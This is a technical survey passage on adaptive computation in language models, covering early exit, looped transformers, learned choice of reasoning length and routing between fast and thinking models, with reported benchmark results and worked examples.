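If a model stops early on one token, it may lack information it needs to process later ones. Most language models are transformers, whose layers use attention, which means that each layer processes the current token using the internal states of earlier tokens at the same depth. If an earlier token exited after layer two, it has no states for the deeper layers. CALM solves this by copying the token's state from the exit layer into the layers it skipped.

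To test whether copying does any harm, Schuster and colleagues used an "oracle" that stops at the first layer whose preferred token matches the final layer's. No real system could use this rule, because finding the stopping point requires running every layer. On news summaries, an eight-layer model with the oracle averaged 1.53 layers per token and scored 38.24 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model. But attention first converts each state into a form specific to the layer, and when the researchers copied these converted states instead, the score fell to 23.02.

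A real system has to estimate confidence instead. Schuster and colleagues compared three signals: the gap between the two highest token probabilities, the similarity between the states of successive layers, and the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the final layer would agree. The probability gap generally needed the fewest layers, but calculating it requires scoring all 32,128 tokens in the vocabulary after each layer. In one summarisation setting, the model used 1.73 layers per token and ran 3.5 times faster, even though the part that writes the text did about twice as much arithmetic. It was still faster because the hardware can score the vocabulary while it computes the next layer.

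CALM also sets its thresholds with a statistical test. The user specifies a tolerance δ for the average loss of quality, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 5%. The system then tries lower and lower thresholds on a set of n sample prompts and calculates:

p = exp(−2n × (δ − measured loss)²), or 1 if the measured loss is above δ

A threshold passes if p is at most 0.05, and the search stops at the first failure. With 1,000 prompts, a tolerance of 0.10 and invented losses, the test would give:

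| Threshold | Measured loss | p | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.000003 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.007 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.17 | No |

A threshold of 0.85 lost only 0.07 on the sample, but the sample is too small to rule out a true loss above 0.10, so the system uses 0.90. Schuster and colleagues use a slightly more powerful version of this test. The guarantee covers the average over many prompts, so a single answer can still be much worse than the full model's.

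The loss can be either the difference from the full model's text or the drop in quality measured against reference answers. With a limit on the drop in quality and the probability gap as the signal, the eight-layer model achieved these savings:

| Task | Layers used, tolerance 0.02 | Speed-up | Layers used, tolerance 0.05 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 3.75 | 1.96× | 1.73 | 3.53× |
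| English to French | 3.19 | 2.10× | 1.96 | 2.73× |
| Questions about a passage | 1.65 | 1.63× | 1.65 | 1.63× |

The short answers to questions gain least because reading the passage takes up much of the time, and CALM speeds up only the writing.

### A fixed budget shared among tokens

With early exit, nobody knows in advance how much computation a text will need. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) fixes the total and lets the network determine where to use it. A small router scores every token before a block of layers. Only the highest-scoring tokens go through the block, and the rest skip it unchanged.

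In the best version, every second block processed only 256 of the 2,048 tokens, and the other blocks processed all of them. Because a restricted block handles an eighth of the tokens, its attention makes a sixty-fourth of the usual comparisons between tokens. A token that skips one block can go through a later one, which early exit does not allow. But because the budget is fixed, a difficult text gets no more computation than an easy one of the same length, and each token's share depends on how the router scores the other tokens.

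Raposo and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. One model with 220 million parameters predicted text slightly better than the best ordinary model trained with the same total computation, and its training steps ran over 60% faster. Models that selected tokens at random did far worse, so the method's success depends on learning which tokens to process. The experiments tested text prediction, not problem solving.

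The method is harder to use when a model generates text, because whether a token is among the top 256 depends on later tokens, which the model has not yet produced. Raposo and colleagues therefore trained a small predictor to guess whether each token would be selected. It was soon right at least 97% of the time, and using it barely reduced the quality of the language model's predictions.

### Repeating the same layers

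A network can also vary its depth by running the same layers several times. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) traces such "looped" language models to designs like the Universal Transformer of 2019. Looped models can do more computation per token without writing out longer reasoning.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. The model runs the first two layers once, loops through the middle four, then runs the last two once. With 32 loops, a token goes through 132 layers. The number of loops varied at random during training, so the model can work with different numbers of them. On school mathematics problems, it scored zero with one loop and between 35% and 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. On a test of science facts, it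 already scored 93.6% with 16 loops, compared with 93.5% with 32.

Geiping and colleagues added an exit rule that needs no extra training. After each loop, the model computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its new prediction and the previous one, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. It stops if the divergence is below 0.0005. Suppose there are two possible tokens. If the probability of one goes from 70% to 75%, the divergence is about 0.006 and the model continues. If it goes only to 71%, the divergence is about 0.0002 and the model stops, although it is far from certain. Because the rule depends on how much the prediction changes, it can stop on an unpredictable token where an entropy rule would continue.

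In what Geiping and colleagues call a preliminary demonstration, early exits lowered the model's score on a conversation benchmark only from 5.63 to 5.56. The model used 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics, so the number of loops does not simply follow what people would find difficult. Missing states are also less of a problem because every loop uses the same weights, which lets attention use the deepest state that each earlier token reached.

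However, *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra loop increases both computation and memory use, because it takes a full pass through the shared layers and standard software stores a separate set of states for each loop.

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reduces both computation and memory use with a router that is trained together with the model. In one version, the router gives each token a fixed number of loops at the start. In another, it selects which tokens continue after each loop. If equal numbers of tokens get one, two and three loops, the average is two, and the model stores a third fewer states than if every token got three. For models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, Bae and colleagues report that the method predicts text better than ordinary models given the same training computation, and processes more text per second. These models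 are small, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

Ouro, a more recent family of looped models, has a learned halting gate. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), Ouro is trained in two stages. The first trains the model and the gate together and encourages exits at all depths, so that the model learns to use every loop. The second trains only the gate, based on how much one more loop would help. This criterion is close to the one-step value of computation, so the gate may also stop too soon when one more loop would not help but two would.

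### Do the savings survive when a system serves many users?

The BranchyNet and CALM speed-ups come from tests on one input at a time. Commercial systems usually process many requests together in a batch, because the hardware then does more work each time it loads a layer's weights. But if even one token in the batch needs the next layer, the hardware still has to run that layer. If each token independently has a 90% chance of being able to stop at a certain layer, all the tokens in a batch of eight can stop there 43% of the time, compared with about 3% for a batch of 32.

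*Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) reports that with simple batching, early exit is hardly faster than running the full model. DREX, a serving system that manages which tokens run which layers, raised throughput by a factor of about 2.2 on Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. But the researchers set the exits artificially, so that 90% of tokens left after a quarter of the layers and 40% of the tokens the system guessed ahead were right. Existing early-exit models lose a lot of quality when tokens exit that often, so the experiment shows that a serving system can preserve the savings from early exits, but not that current models can achieve those savings without that loss.

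*River-LLM* (2026) estimates that letting individual tokens exit early could in theory make a one-billion-parameter Llama model up to 3.3 times faster, and identifies missing states as the main obstacle. It describes existing early-exit methods as largely confined to academic research.

Looped models should be easier to batch, since tokens on their second and tenth loops use the same weights and can be processed together. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) tested this with Ouro and with the model from Geiping and colleagues. They recorded each token's exit in advance and replayed it during the timed runs, so their experiments test the scheduling but not a gate that decides during the run. Researchers are still examining whether such gates save computation at all, as in *Do Halting Heads Really Save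 Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026).

### When an early answer is confident but wrong

Early exit relies on an intermediate signal to show when further layers are unnecessary. CALM's oracle shows how far real signals are from ideal. It used about 1.5 layers per token for summaries and 1.3 for translation without losing quality, while the probability gap used 3.75 and 3.19 even with a tolerance of 0.02. Part of this difference comes from the caution built into the statistical guarantee. The rest comes from tokens whose predictions had already settled while the probability gap still indicated uncertainty.

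The opposite mistake, stopping too soon, affects the answer itself. Schuster and colleagues measured how well their small classifier recognised tokens that needed more layers, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. For translation, the score was 0.51 after the first layer, 0.34 after the fourth and 0.24 after the seventh. The later scores are low partly because few tokens still need another layer by then, and rare cases are harder to identify.

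Suppose BranchyNet's first exit gives "dog" a probability of 98% for a photograph of a cat. The entropy is about 0.1, below the ResNet threshold of 0.3, so the network returns "dog" even if later layers would have corrected it. The overall error rate limits how common such mistakes can be, but sometimes too loosely to be useful. LeNet with exits was wrong on 0.75% of digits overall, so at most 0.8% of its first-exit answers were wrong. AlexNet was wrong on about 21% of photographs, so its first exit could have made many confident errors, although the threshold there required near-total certainty.

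Later layers can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose 1,000 inputs leave early, and the engineers then run them through the full network to compare:

| | Full network right | Full network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early answer right | 900 | 25 |
| Early answer wrong | 35 | 40 |

The early answers are 92.5% accurate and the full network's are 93.5%, so stopping early loses one percentage point. The later layers corrected 35 wrong answers and made 25 right ones wrong. CALM's measure of lost quality counts the 35 but doesn't subtract the 25, so it would record a loss of 3.5 points, and CALM might set a stricter threshold than necessary. Measuring agreement with the full network overstates the loss even more, because it also counts the 25 right early answers as mistakes.

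Schuster and colleagues report a few cases in which the early output scored better against the reference than the full model's, but neither these examples nor benchmark averages show how often this happens. The looped model's science score, for instance, was almost the same with 16 and 32 loops, which could mean that the extra loops changed few answers or that they corrected about as many as they made wrong.

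A threshold that works on one kind of input may also fail on another. CALM's guarantee applies only if new prompts come from the same source as the sample, so a threshold calibrated on news articles has no guarantee for legal contracts. Banino and colleagues tested a change in difficulty by training networks on the odd-or-even task with lists of up to 48 relevant entries, then testing them on lists with 49 to 96. On the longer lists, PonderNet was almost always right and increased its average number of steps from about three to five, while ACT did no better than chance. This shows that learned halting can adapt to harder inputs, but the evidence comes from only one artificial task. ACT may also have failed because of the method it learned for solving the problem, rather than its halting rule.

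Exit depths alone may not reveal a drop in quality. Schwethelm and colleagues found that, at a given threshold, tokens exited at similar depths across three collections of text, including chat conversations and scientific papers. A network could therefore exit just as early on unfamiliar inputs while making more mistakes. To check for this, an operator can run a random sample of requests through every layer and compare the results with the early-exit answers. This takes extra computation but doesn't require knowing the correct answers, although it can't detect errors that the early exit and the full network share. Someone could also design inputs that delay the network's exits.

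## How does a reasoning model settle how long to think?

Early exit varies how many layers process a token. A reasoning model can also vary how many tokens it writes before it answers. The user or developer partly controls this number with a setting, but the model normally ends its own reasoning by producing a token that marks the end.

### Switches, effort levels and budgets

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, describe three kinds of setting in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download:

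| Setting | Example | What the user fixes | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off switch | Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5 | Whether there is a separate reasoning stage | How long the reasoning is, and how much working the answer contains |
| Effort level | gpt-oss | Low, medium or high | How many tokens that level means for this question |
| Token budget | Seed-OSS | The maximum length of the reasoning | Whether to stop before the maximum |

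A hosted service can let users turn thinking on or off by choosing between model names. *DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that until April 2026, two names in DeepSeek's service led to the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, one with thinking on and the other with it off. This group is different from the neuroscientists Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty.

A reasoning model can still write a long answer with thinking switched off. Ning and colleagues measured how many tokens Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, wrote for two sets of mathematics problems. With thinking off, it averaged 1,700 tokens on MATH500 and 12,800 on AIME 2025, a much harder set of 30 competition problems. An answer of 12,800 tokens must include a lot of working. With thinking on, the averages were 9,100 and 23,100. The model wrote more for the harder problems under both settings, although nobody had told it which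 problems were hard. Switching thinking off shortens other models' output more sharply. Seed-OSS averaged 915 tokens with thinking off and 13,500 with it on.

An effort level does not correspond to a number of tokens. Developers presumably train a model to reason longer at "high", but we can't tell from the setting how they do this or how consistently the model follows it.

A token budget sets the maximum number of tokens a model can use for reasoning, and there are two ways to apply it. The instructions can state the budget and leave the model to keep to it. Seed-OSS, for example, can write itself notes about how many tokens it has used and how many remain. Alternatively, the software can interrupt the reasoning at the limit and make the model answer. With either method, a model with a budget of 16,000 tokens may still stop after 500.

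Adaptive methods choose the setting for each question, so the user doesn't have to guess.

### Choosing the setting for each question

HRBench groups adaptive methods by when they choose how long to think. The simplest is a prompt that tells the model to assess the problem and then leave its reasoning empty or make it brief or thorough. Another method adds a routing step, in which a short call of at most 256 tokens classifies the question and a second call answers it with the selected setting. In a third, the model starts without thinking and switches to thinking when its output shows signs of uncertainty. Training can improve the choice in any of these methods. The next section covers routing between separate models.

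Ning and colleagues tested all three methods without extra training on six models, from 2 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. The tasks were MATH500, AIME 2025, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming problems (LiveCodeBench and Codeforces). Qwen3.5-9B gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Average tokens |
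|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 85.0 | 70.0 | 54.5 | 21.6 | 23.5 | 16,400 |
| Never think | 86.8 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 5,500 |
| Prompt | 85.4 | 80.0 | 63.1 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 12,400 |
| Routing step | 85.8 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 29.9 | 29.2 | 14,300 |
| Switch on uncertainty | 84.8 | 63.3 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 21,200 |

The prompt beat constant thinking on every task and used 24% fewer tokens, but its ten-point lead on AIME is only three problems. The routing step saved fewer tokens. It sent 93% of the GPQA questions to thinking mode, even though thinking hardly helped on them.

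In HRBench's implementation, the last method decides whether to switch to thinking only after the model has finished an answer without it. A program checks the uncertainty of each token, and if three tokens exceed a threshold, or more than 5% of them do, the model starts again with thinking on. A long answer will easily contain three uncertain tokens, and all 30 AIME problems triggered a second attempt. The method therefore used more computation than thinking from the start. It also solved two fewer AIME problems than constant thinking, but since both methods ended up thinking about every problem, differences of two or three problems on this test mean little.

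Ning and colleagues conclude that prompting consistently gives the best trade-off, but their results for other models contradict this. On gpt-oss-20B, average accuracy was 32.9% with the prompt and 36.4% with constant thinking. On Seed-OSS the figures were 46.3% and 51.5%, and the other two methods did worse still. Both models used far fewer tokens with the prompt, so it may still be a reasonable choice despite the lower accuracy. On the largest model, Kimi-K2.5, the prompt again improved accuracy (80.8% against 73.9%) while saving tokens. For Qwen3.5-9B, every printed average is ten points below the mean of the five scores it summarises, but this doesn't affect the differences between methods.

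When Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for each method on mathematics problems, average accuracy changed by only about a point, but the trained routing step reduced average length from 14,300 tokens to 5,000. On AIME, it averaged 7,100 tokens with no loss of accuracy, even though the model that wrote the answers was unchanged and used 12,800 tokens even with thinking off. The router could also assign small thinking budgets, which may explain the reduction, but a result this large needs replication.

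### Training a model to pick its own mode

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to begin each response with one of three tokens, NoThink, Short or Long, and then reason accordingly. The same model therefore chooses how long to think and does the reasoning. They used a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length.

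The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is common for reasoning models. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, here eight, and each gets a reward. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Because the mode token is part of the response, the model learns to choose a mode the same way it learns to solve the problem.

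A correct answer earns:

reward = b × γᴸ

L is the number of tokens after the mode token. The starting reward b is 1.3 for NoThink, 1.2 for Short and 1.0 for Long. The factor γ is 0.99984 for NoThink and 0.99994 for Short, so their rewards shrink with every token. For Long, γ is 1, so the reward stays the same at any length. A wrong answer earns 0, and a response without a mode token earns −0.5.

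Rewards alone would not stop the model from writing "Short" and then reasoning at length. Kassenaar and colleagues therefore added caps of 1,024 tokens for NoThink and 3,000 for Short. An answer that comes after the cap counts as wrong. Together, the rewards and caps give the following values for a correct answer:

| Tokens used | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
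| 900 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A problem that takes 500 tokens to solve earns the most reward under NoThink, and one that takes 5,000 earns a reward only under Long. The model does not know in advance how many tokens a problem will take, so it has to learn how much thinking different problems tend to need.

At first the model never produced a mode token, so for the first half of training Kassenaar and colleagues forced two of the eight responses into each of the three modes and left the other two free. They also added a balance term, which rewards correct answers in modes used less than a third of the time. For example, if Short makes up an eighth of the free responses, a correct Short answer gains 1/3 − 1/8, or about 0.21. The term also penalises wrong answers in overused modes other than Long, which handles the hardest problems.

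By the end of training, the model chose NoThink for about 20% of responses, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. The table compares it with the model before training, averaged over three training runs:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 79.6% | 78.2% | 4,743 | 2,810 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 83.1% | 78.1% | 1,930 | 459 |
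| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 24.8% | 24.9% | 12,266 | 10,716 |

On MATH500, the model used 41% fewer tokens and lost 1.4 points of accuracy. On GSM8K, it cut its token use by more but lost five points, so it seems to have treated many of these problems as easier than they were. Its tendency to answer easy problems briefly did transfer to GSM8K, even though it had trained only on the harder MATH problems.

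### Does the model sort problems by difficulty?

After training, the model's answers were more accurate in the two brief modes than in Long mode. Kassenaar and colleagues infer that the model sorts problems by difficulty and uses the brief modes for the easy ones.

The brief modes probably owe their high accuracy to the problems the model sends them, rather than to brief reasoning being more accurate. Among separate models trained to always use one mode, less reasoning gave worse results on the same problems. On MATH500, the NoThink model scored 66.8%, the Short model 72.7% and the Long model 80.2%. The model that chooses its own mode also used NoThink mostly on the easiest of MATH500's official difficulty levels and Long mostly on the hardest, although training never used those levels.

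The inference about sorting is therefore well supported, but good arbitration requires more than sorting. Suppose a model can solve 100 problems in any mode and another 100 in none. It sends the first group to NoThink and the second to Long. Accuracy is 100% in NoThink and 0% in Long, which looks like perfect sorting, but all the tokens used in Long are wasted because the extra reasoning doesn't solve any more problems.

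A better test is to compare the model's choices with random ones. Sending a random 31% of MATH500 problems to the Long model and the rest to the Short model would use the same 2,810 tokens on average and score about 75.1%. The model that chose its own mode scored 78.2%, so its choices appear to add about three points. The same calculation gives an advantage of about 2.4 points on GSM8K and almost none on AIME, where the model reasoned at length on nearly every problem. Some of this advantage could come from training the three modes together, if that improves each mode. Running the trained model on every problem in all three modes would settle the question by showing which problems only the Long mode solves.

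### Why training can collapse to one mode

Training often drives a model to use the same mode for everything, which researchers call mode collapse. The process reinforces itself. If Long earns slightly more reward early on, the model uses it more and produces fewer brief answers for comparison. Once the model picks Long 95% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no brief answer, and at 99%, more than nine in ten contain none. When every response in a group uses the same mode, GRPO cannot learn from that group that another mode would have been better.

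Kassenaar and colleagues first tried a two-mode version on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In every configuration, the model collapsed to a single mode within 30 to 50 training steps, and the reward settings determined whether that mode was Short or Long. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens, and more reasoning did not fix the failures, so there was little to gain from choosing between modes. Always using Short would have been sensible if it had shortened responses, but without length caps, Short responses averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as Long ones.

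It is less certain that the three-mode version would stay balanced over a longer run. In the last third of training, Kassenaar and colleagues made the rewards equal across modes and gradually removed the balance term, but only the final five of the 90 steps ran entirely without that term.

*Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses collapse in models that handle both images and text. Its prompt tells the model to answer directly if it can do so reliably and otherwise to request a "thinking tool". No such tool exists, and the request only makes the model's choice visible. The software then tells the model to reason before answering.

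Fang and colleagues then regulate the choice at two levels. Across each batch of training problems, a controller tracks how often the model uses each mode and how accurate each mode is. If direct answers are more accurate by over two percentage points but make up less than 20% of responses, the controller lowers the reward for thinking in the next batch. It does the reverse if thinking is more accurate but direct answers make up over 80% of responses. It also intervenes when either mode exceeds 98% of responses, whatever the accuracy.

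The other level concerns individual problems. The model attempts each one four times directly and four times with thinking, and the results determine a small reward for choosing the better mode:

| Correct directly | Correct with thinking | Label | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Must think | Rewards thinking |
| 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Safe to answer directly | Rewards direct answers |
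| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Uncertain | None |

This comparison comes close to measuring the benefit of thinking, which per-mode accuracy cannot do. But the last row is an odd choice for a method that aims to save computation. If both modes always succeed, thinking is wasted, yet the model gets no reward for skipping it. Fang and colleagues tested a looser rule that treats these questions as safe to answer directly. With this rule, the smaller of their two models (4 billion parameters) thought about 13% of questions instead of 52%, but its overall score fell from 71.6 to 68.3. Four attempts may be too few to show that a direct answer is safe.

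On 11 tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.6 overall, compared with 70.7 for a version that always thought. The 8-billion-parameter model thought on 38% of questions and scored 72.2, compared with 71.9 for its always-thinking version. On mathematics, however, both models lost almost five points. With two or eight attempts per mode instead of four, the smaller model's overall score was about 70.4, slightly below the version that always thought.

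Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, prevent collapse by forcing half of the training responses into each mode, so that both always appear in the comparison. They also argue that the usual penalty for length falls on the wrong tokens. Once a model has chosen to think, a long correct solution is what it should produce, and a penalty on the whole response makes such solutions less likely. ADaPT therefore puts the pressure to be efficient only on the token that selects the mode:

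reward for thinking = α × (γ − direct accuracy) + (1 − α) × (thinking accuracy − direct accuracy)

Here γ is the accuracy at which a direct answer counts as good enough, and α sets how much that standard matters. With γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the reward for thinking is −0.05 if both modes are right 90% of the time, so ties favour the direct answer when it is good enough. If direct answers are right 40% of the time and thinking 80%, the reward is +0.4. If both modes are right only 10% of the time, the reward is still +0.35, because the first term of the formula rewards thinking about hard problems whether or not it helps.

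Collapse can also happen when a model learns from stored answers instead of generating new ones, as Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026) explain in another paper called *Learning When to Think*. The stored direct answers and long chains of reasoning often come from different models, and some training methods weight each one by how probable it is under a single reference model. If the reference is a model that answers directly, a long chain of reasoning gets almost no weight, however good it is, because that model would almost never produce it. Training then produces a model that always answers directly. If the reference is a reasoning model, training produces one that always reasons at length.

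Lin and colleagues use a mixture of both models as the reference and correct for how often each type of answer appears in the data. They wanted an even mixture, but 70% of their stored answers were direct, so they weight each direct answer by 0.5/0.7 (about 0.71) and each long one by 0.5/0.3 (about 1.67). The trained model reasoned at length on 24% of questions across four benchmarks.

### Using drafts to decide whether to think

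A system can also decide without training the model. In DART, a method from Lee, Hong and colleagues, the model writes a few short drafts with thinking off. If they all give the same answer, DART returns it. Otherwise, the model tries again with thinking on. This resembles a cascade, except that the same model makes both attempts.

DART normally uses two drafts, but its rule works with any number. With four drafts and invented answers, it would treat three questions as follows:

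| Question | Drafts | Correct answer | What DART does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 24 | Returns 24 | Right, with no thinking |
| B | 24, 36, 24, 24 | 36 | Thinks | May find the right answer |
| C | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 36 | Returns 24 | Wrong, with no thinking |

On question B, a majority vote would have returned 24, but DART thinks if even one draft gives a different answer. DART can't distinguish question C from question A because it has no information except the drafts. More drafts would help only a little. If the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, two drafts agree on it 81% of the time and four drafts 66% of the time. If it gives the wrong answer only 50% of the time, the figures are 25% and 6%. Extra drafts therefore catch errors that vary between attempts, but not errors the model repeats.

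For questions that go to thinking mode, DART also sets a token budget. It measures the average entropy of the tokens in the drafts, which is how uncertain the model was as it wrote them. A curve fitted to earlier problems converts this entropy into an expected number of thinking tokens, and DART multiplies that number by 1.5 for safety. If the entropy of question B's drafts corresponds to 1,800 tokens, the budget is 2,700. Another question with the same three-to-one split could get a larger or smaller budget, because DART bases the budget on entropy rather than on how many drafts disagree.

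Qwen3-8B's two drafts agreed on 78% of the 500 problems in MATH500, and the shared answer was right 90.8% of the time. Overall accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 85.6% when the model always used thinking, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.066). In 36 of the 59 errors, both drafts gave the same wrong answer, as in question C.

DART reduced thinking tokens by 67%, but its drafts also use tokens, so total tokens fell by only 35%. On harder Olympiad problems, the drafts agreed less often, and total tokens fell by only 9%. Accuracy on those problems was 69.8%, compared with 71.5% when the model always thought.

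The budget seems to matter less than the drafts. In 9 of 14 comparisons, DART's accuracy was the same with and without its individual budgets. When Lee and colleagues gave every question that needed thinking the same budget, accuracy stayed between 69% and 73% for any budget from 1,000 to 49,000 tokens. Scores in this test are lower overall because they used stricter answer extraction. The individual budgets may still save tokens, but a shorter limit for everyone might save about as many.

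Agreement between drafts is a poor signal on multiple-choice questions, because drafts that choose from only a few options often agree by chance. On two of three multiple-choice tests, agreement had no detectable relationship with whether the model would be right after thinking.

The large gains that Lee and colleagues report for programming need even more caution, because DART accepts the drafts there if both pass the tests that later grade the answer. An accepted program is therefore always correct. Nobody has those tests when a user asks for a new program. When they used only half of each problem's tests to accept drafts, accuracy fell by at most 3.7 points, but that half still came from the grading tests.

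### When longer reasoning helps

Comparing one model in both modes is a fairly direct way to measure the benefit of reasoning. Li and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model they had trained:

| Task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, thinking | Tokens, direct | Tokens, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 86.1% | 83.5% | 24 | 385 |
| School science (ARC) | 85.3% | 87.7% | 42 | 327 |
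| School word problems (GSM8K) | 84.7% | 91.4% | 152 | 803 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 67.2% | 78.2% | 427 | 1,541 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 31.7% | 40.2% | 795 | 3,071 |

Reasoning helped most in mathematics and slightly reduced accuracy on common-sense questions, with responses 16 times as long. Fang and colleagues found similar results with images, although they compared separately trained models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised the mathematics score from 43.4 to 71.9 but made almost no difference to reading charts and documents (91.5 in both cases).

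The benefit of thinking also depends on the model. In the HRBench results, Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better on MATH500 with thinking off, but it still wrote 1,700 tokens, compared with 427 for Li and colleagues' model. When thinking doesn't help, the model may already be doing enough reasoning in its answer.

Some of the evidence that reasoning hurts accuracy may come from how researchers ran the tests. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.6% of problems with unrestricted thinking and 35.9% with no thinking. But it solved 43.7% when its thinking was limited to 16,384 tokens, though it used about as many tokens on average as it did with no limit. HRBench allows 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, so unrestricted reasoning may often have left too few tokens to write the program.

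Lee and colleagues report a similarly puzzling result on HumanEval, another programming test. Thinking reduced accuracy for the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but raised it from 55.5% to 85.4% for the model with 1.7 billion. With thinking on, that small model beat all three larger ones by more than 12 percentage points. A fault in how the larger models' programs were generated or extracted seems more likely than overthinking, which could hardly explain so large a reversal.

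A token limit can also make short reasoning look worse than it is by cutting off responses before they finish. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a single limit of 2,000 tokens for both reasoning and answer on MATH500, the limit cut off 86% of its responses and the model scored 13.5%. Accuracy rose to about 72% at 20,000 tokens and stayed there up to 60,000. At these higher limits, nearly every response ended before reaching the limit, so raising it further did not make the model reason for longer, and the plateau does not show that longer reasoning is useless.

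In one HRBench comparison, longer reasoning did not improve Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MATH500. Under ordinary thinking, the model averaged 9,100 tokens per problem and scored 85.0%. With its thinking budget set to 16,384 tokens, it averaged 16,300 tokens and scored 84.4%.

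## How do deployed routers choose between a fast and a thinking model?

Companies have often kept both a fast model and a thinking model and used a router to send each query to one of them, though a router would be of little use if one model always stopped thinking at the right moment. Most routing systems either predict from the query which model is needed or let the fast model try first and then check its answer.

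### Predicting from the query or checking the answer

A predictive router estimates whether the stronger model is worth using before either model has written anything. If it knew each model's chance of being right, it could apply the value of computation directly:

use the thinking model if V × (P_think − P_fast) > C_think − C_fast

P is a model's chance of answering correctly, C is its cost, and V is what a correct answer is worth. Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents and thinking costs 4 cents more. Thinking is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 8 percentage points. With invented chances:

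| Query | Fast model | Thinking model | Gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 99% | 99% | 0 points | Fast |
| How much tax do I owe on these three incomes? | 55% | 80% | 25 points | Thinking |
| Will this share price rise tomorrow? | 50% | 50% | 0 points | Fast |

The share price is the hardest question for both models, but paying for thinking there would be a waste.

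Real routers have to learn these chances, or something close to them. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, used this rule:

use the strong model if P(strong model wins | query) ≥ α

A model "wins" if people prefer its answer. Ong and colleagues estimated the probability that the strong model wins from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers. The operator sets the threshold α, and a higher α sends fewer queries to the strong model. With GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the cheap one, their best router trained on votes alone reached 95% of GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, while sending GPT-4 only 26% of them. A router that chose queries at random would have had to send GPT-4 about half of them to reach the same score.

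On exam questions from the MMLU test, however, the routers trained only on votes did about as well as random selection. They improved once Ong and colleagues added roughly 1,500 exam questions with known answers to the training data. The researchers attributed the initial failure to the exam questions being unlike those people ask on Chatbot Arena. A router that saves a lot on familiar queries can therefore do no better than random selection on unfamiliar ones.

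In *FrugalGPT* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou built a cascade, which tries models in turn until one gives an answer that seems reliable enough. They trained a small model to read the query and the answer and score the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. To classify news headlines about the price of gold, the cascade started with the cheap model GPT-J and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and then GPT-4. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was about 1.5 percentage points more accurate. A cascade can be more accurate than its best model because the cheaper models get some queries right that the expensive one gets wrong.

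FrugalGPT matched the accuracy of the best single model while cutting costs by 98% on the headlines, 73% on a legal classification task and 59% on questions about a passage. These tasks have short answers, which are easier to score than an essay or a long program, and the prices date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a cascade would save now.

A cascade also makes people wait, because it has to finish and score the fast model's answer before showing it. If it shows the answer sooner, it may have to withdraw it. A predictive router adds only a short delay at the start, which suits a chat product better.

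### Simple rules are hard to beat

A router should at least do better than sending every query to one model or choosing between the two models at random for the same total cost. These baselines can be hard to beat, as the untrained routing step in HRBench showed on graduate science questions.

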